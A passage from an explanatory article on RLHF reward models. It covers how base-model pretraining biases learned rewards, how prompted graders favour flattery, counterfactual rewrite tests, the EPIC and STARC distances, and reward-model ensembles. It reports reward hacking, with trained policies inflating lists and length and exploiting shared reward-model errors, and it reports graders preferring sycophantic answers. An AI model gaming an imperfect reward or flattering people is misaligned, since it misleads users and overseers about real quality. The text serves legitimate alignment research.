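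Refitting also has a drawback, because it keeps changing the reward. If the trained model matched the demonstrations on the averages of all 44 terms, the best classifier would give every answer even odds and the reward would be constant. That is the degenerate reward Ng and Russell wanted to exclude. PARED can make a model resemble its demonstrations, but its final classifier is a poor record of what the demonstrator values and a poor candidate for transfer.

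### What the pretrained network fills in

Most reward models have no named features and start from a pretrained language model. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that the reward model may inherit and amplify signals in the language model that are unrelated to preferences.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of the starting network by pretraining five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. Fine-tuning each copy five times gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 reward models of the largest size were almost equally accurate, averaging 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

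They differed much more when each had to pick the best of several new summaries:

| Number of summaries | Same pretraining, same pick | Different pretraining, same pick |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74% | 62% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% |

The scores suggest that the top summaries are not equally good, so it matters which one a reward model picks. When a reward model chose among 64 summaries, its pick beat a random summary by an average of 2.21 points on its own scores, but by 1.68 points on the scores of models with a different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent improvement showed up only in the scores of the model that made the choice.

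Those networks learned from the same text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) instead compared reward models that started from different pretrained models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. It scored every word or word fragment in the vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Across ten leading reward models, those from Llama tended to give higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those from Gemma to words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same comparisons. The Llama version gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variants of "Love". Both words answer the same prompt, so a prompt constant can't explain the difference.

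The language models themselves differed in the same way before any reward training. Under the formula behind DPO, the log ratio of two models' probabilities is the reward that would turn the first model into the second. Christian and colleagues calculated this reward for Gemma and Llama, giving little weight to words that neither model would use. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of model sizes.

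They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two shrank early but persisted through the last two thirds of training. With another dataset, closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model trained from a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Two reward models from another group differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method deliberately preserved abilities of the base model.

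More comparisons narrowed the gap, so part of it is estimation error. The rest may persist because raters rarely compare anything like "love" with "freedom", so the scores for such answers depend on the base model. One-word answers are an unusual test. The results show that the choice of base model affects the learned reward, but not which base model comes closer to what people value.

### Graders with written principles

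A developer can also prompt a language model with written principles and let it grade answers directly. The principles are a selection rule that anyone can read, but they leave many cases open. For example, an instruction to be honest without being unkind doesn't specify how to tell a poet that the poem is bad. The grader's own training settles such cases, so two graders given the same principles can apply different reward functions.

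Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared three prompted graders, including GPT-4o, with people. The graders preferred the more flattering of two answers about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people did so about half the time. Newer graders may do better, and a principle against flattery would probably help, but the developer has to know about the problem to write one. Swapping the grader for another model, or rewording a principle without changing its meaning, would show how much of the reward comes from the written principles.

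### Retraining, and testing on the right answers

The first test of any selected reward is to repeat the training with other seeds and other base models. Retraining only the output layer takes the least compute and is still informative. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) kept one Gemma network fixed and trained ten output layers on the same comparisons. The ten layers' scores for identical answers varied substantially, and constant offsets alone could not explain the variation.

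Developers should test whether reward models disagree on answers from the policy they are training, sampled at several points in its training. Held-out comparisons are a poor test of this, as the 25 T5 reward models showed. When Eisenstein and colleagues sampled from the policy during RLHF, the reward models' rankings of new summaries agreed less and less as training went on. Agreement fell most with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining.

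Razin and colleagues found that reward models that rank every pair the same way can still train a policy at very different speeds. Agreement is also weak evidence of correctness, because reward models that learned from the same raters will share those raters' mistakes, such as taking a confident answer for a correct one.

### Changing one property at a time

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers can't establish whether a reward model favors length, because the long answers might also be more accurate. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model to rewrite each answer with the aim of changing a single property, such as length. The rewriter also makes unrequested changes, like correcting typos, so the method rewrites the result a second time to restore the original property. It then compares the reward model's scores for the two rewrites, which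 have both had their typos corrected.

In one test, researchers added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant also removed the typos and raised the score to −5.6, making the vowel appear to lower it by 2 points. Rewriting it again to begin with a vowel left the score at −5.6, so the vowel had no effect.

The method gives correct averages if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to the property's effect. When applied to leading reward models, it gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than a comparison of averages did. Some of the reported bias toward long answers may therefore come from how researchers measured it.

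A reward model may be right to respond to a property, since people may like the property too. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double rewrite to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per property. On average, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4 percent of cases. The figure was about 15 percent for lists but above 50 percent for jargon and vagueness.

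The training data partly explain this. When only one of two answers used jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time, and when only one used a list, they had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. A reward model can learn such a preference and apply it where people would not. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses reduced the disagreement only to 32.5 percent.

These methods find only the properties that someone thinks to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for candidate properties automatically. It identified six, and training against them made three reward models more robust on two benchmarks of reward-model errors.

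CausalRM, the method of Yang and colleagues, works without naming any properties. It splits the network's internal representation into a part that determines the reward and a part that should contain no information about raters' choices. They report that the resulting reward is less sensitive to length and flattery. However, if the better answer in the data is always the longer one, length predicts choices just as accurately as quality does, and it is unclear why this training would remove length from the reward.

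Reber and colleagues point out that even a correct measurement of a reward model's sensitivity does not show how a policy trained on that model will behave.

### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Comparing two rewards number by number would treat equivalent rewards as different. The *EPIC* distance of Gleave and colleagues first replaces each reward with a standard member of its class:

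$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent random draws. Any potential shaping cancels. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standardized rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. A small distance guarantees low regret even under new dynamics, as long as the chosen transitions cover those that the optimal policies will meet.

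Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC ignores what is known about the environment. Their family of distances uses the transition probabilities and also disregards differences that come only from redistributing rewards among chance outcomes. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and it gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret.

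The two exercise tables from earlier, with $v=(0,0)$ and $v=(10,0)$, have a STARC distance of zero, because both rank policies the same way as long as exercise leads to fitness. Their EPIC distance is 0.91 when every combination of today's condition, action and tomorrow's condition has equal weight. Those combinations include exercising and still being unfit the next day, which never happens in the original example but would happen during the illness, when the two tables predict very different behavior. If we recalculate STARC with the illness in the dynamics, the distance rises to its maximum. STARC is therefore suited to comparing rewards in a known environment, while EPIC can reveal differences that could cause problems in an unknown one.

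EPIC and STARC distances are easier to define than to compute. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that exact EPIC needs the reward of every transition, which is feasible only in small environments. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC. In a simulated robot arm, however, the STARC distance estimated from samples was 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, instead of zero. The estimate for opposite rewards was 1.71, which was also inaccurate but correctly larger.

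For single chatbot answers, the discount factor is zero, and EPIC's standard form is an answer's reward minus the average for its prompt. Subtracting the average removes the prompt constant, and the correlation removes the common unit. The EPIC distance between the two earlier rewards, which scored answer D at 1 and at 11, is therefore zero, although a filter with a fixed threshold would treat them differently.

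Measuring a reward model's distance also requires a reference reward, and outside benchmarks nobody has the true one. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models from different methods and data, arguing that a larger group is more likely to be right. That argument is reasonable only if the errors of the models in a group are independent.

### Keeping several rewards

If several rewards fit the data but disagree about new answers, a developer can keep them all and prefer answers that score well under each. Suppose one reward model scores answer A at 5 and answer B at 1, while another scores A at −2 and B at 1. A has the higher average, 1.5 compared with 1. A cautious developer who goes by the lowest score would choose B, accepting a slightly lower average to avoid the −2.

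Prompt constants are harmless in a single reward model, but they can change the choice when several models are combined by taking the lowest score. The second model fits the comparisons equally well with 10 added to both its scores, but A's lowest score is then 5 and B's is still 1, so the cautious choice becomes A. The average favors A by 0.5 with or without the added 10. To limit the effect of these constants, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair toward zero.

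Their ensembles of five reward models did help. When a single reward model of the largest size picked the best of 64 summaries, its choice beat the starting model's summary 85.3 percent of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3 percent when the five shared a pretraining run, and to 90.0 percent when each was pretrained separately. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons judged the summaries, so all three figures may be too high. Using the lowest of the five scores instead of the average did no better at this size, and only slightly better with the smallest models.

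But the ensembles did not prevent errors that all their members shared. In RLHF for a helpful assistant, the share of answers in list form rose from about 8 percent in the raters' data to roughly 50 percent. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. All the members scored these changes as improvements, so comparing their scores did not reveal the errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble grows, the trained policy converges on the policy that fits the ensemble's average reward, including any bias in that average.

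Pretraining five networks is too expensive for most developers. Combining reward models built on different companies' base models would cost less and, judging by the contrast between Llama and Gemma, might add more variety. A developer with a limited budget can use it well by having people label the answers on which the reward models disagree. If the models all make the same mistake, only outside evidence will reveal it, such as people's judgments when shown the trained model's lists next to plain paragraphs with the same content.
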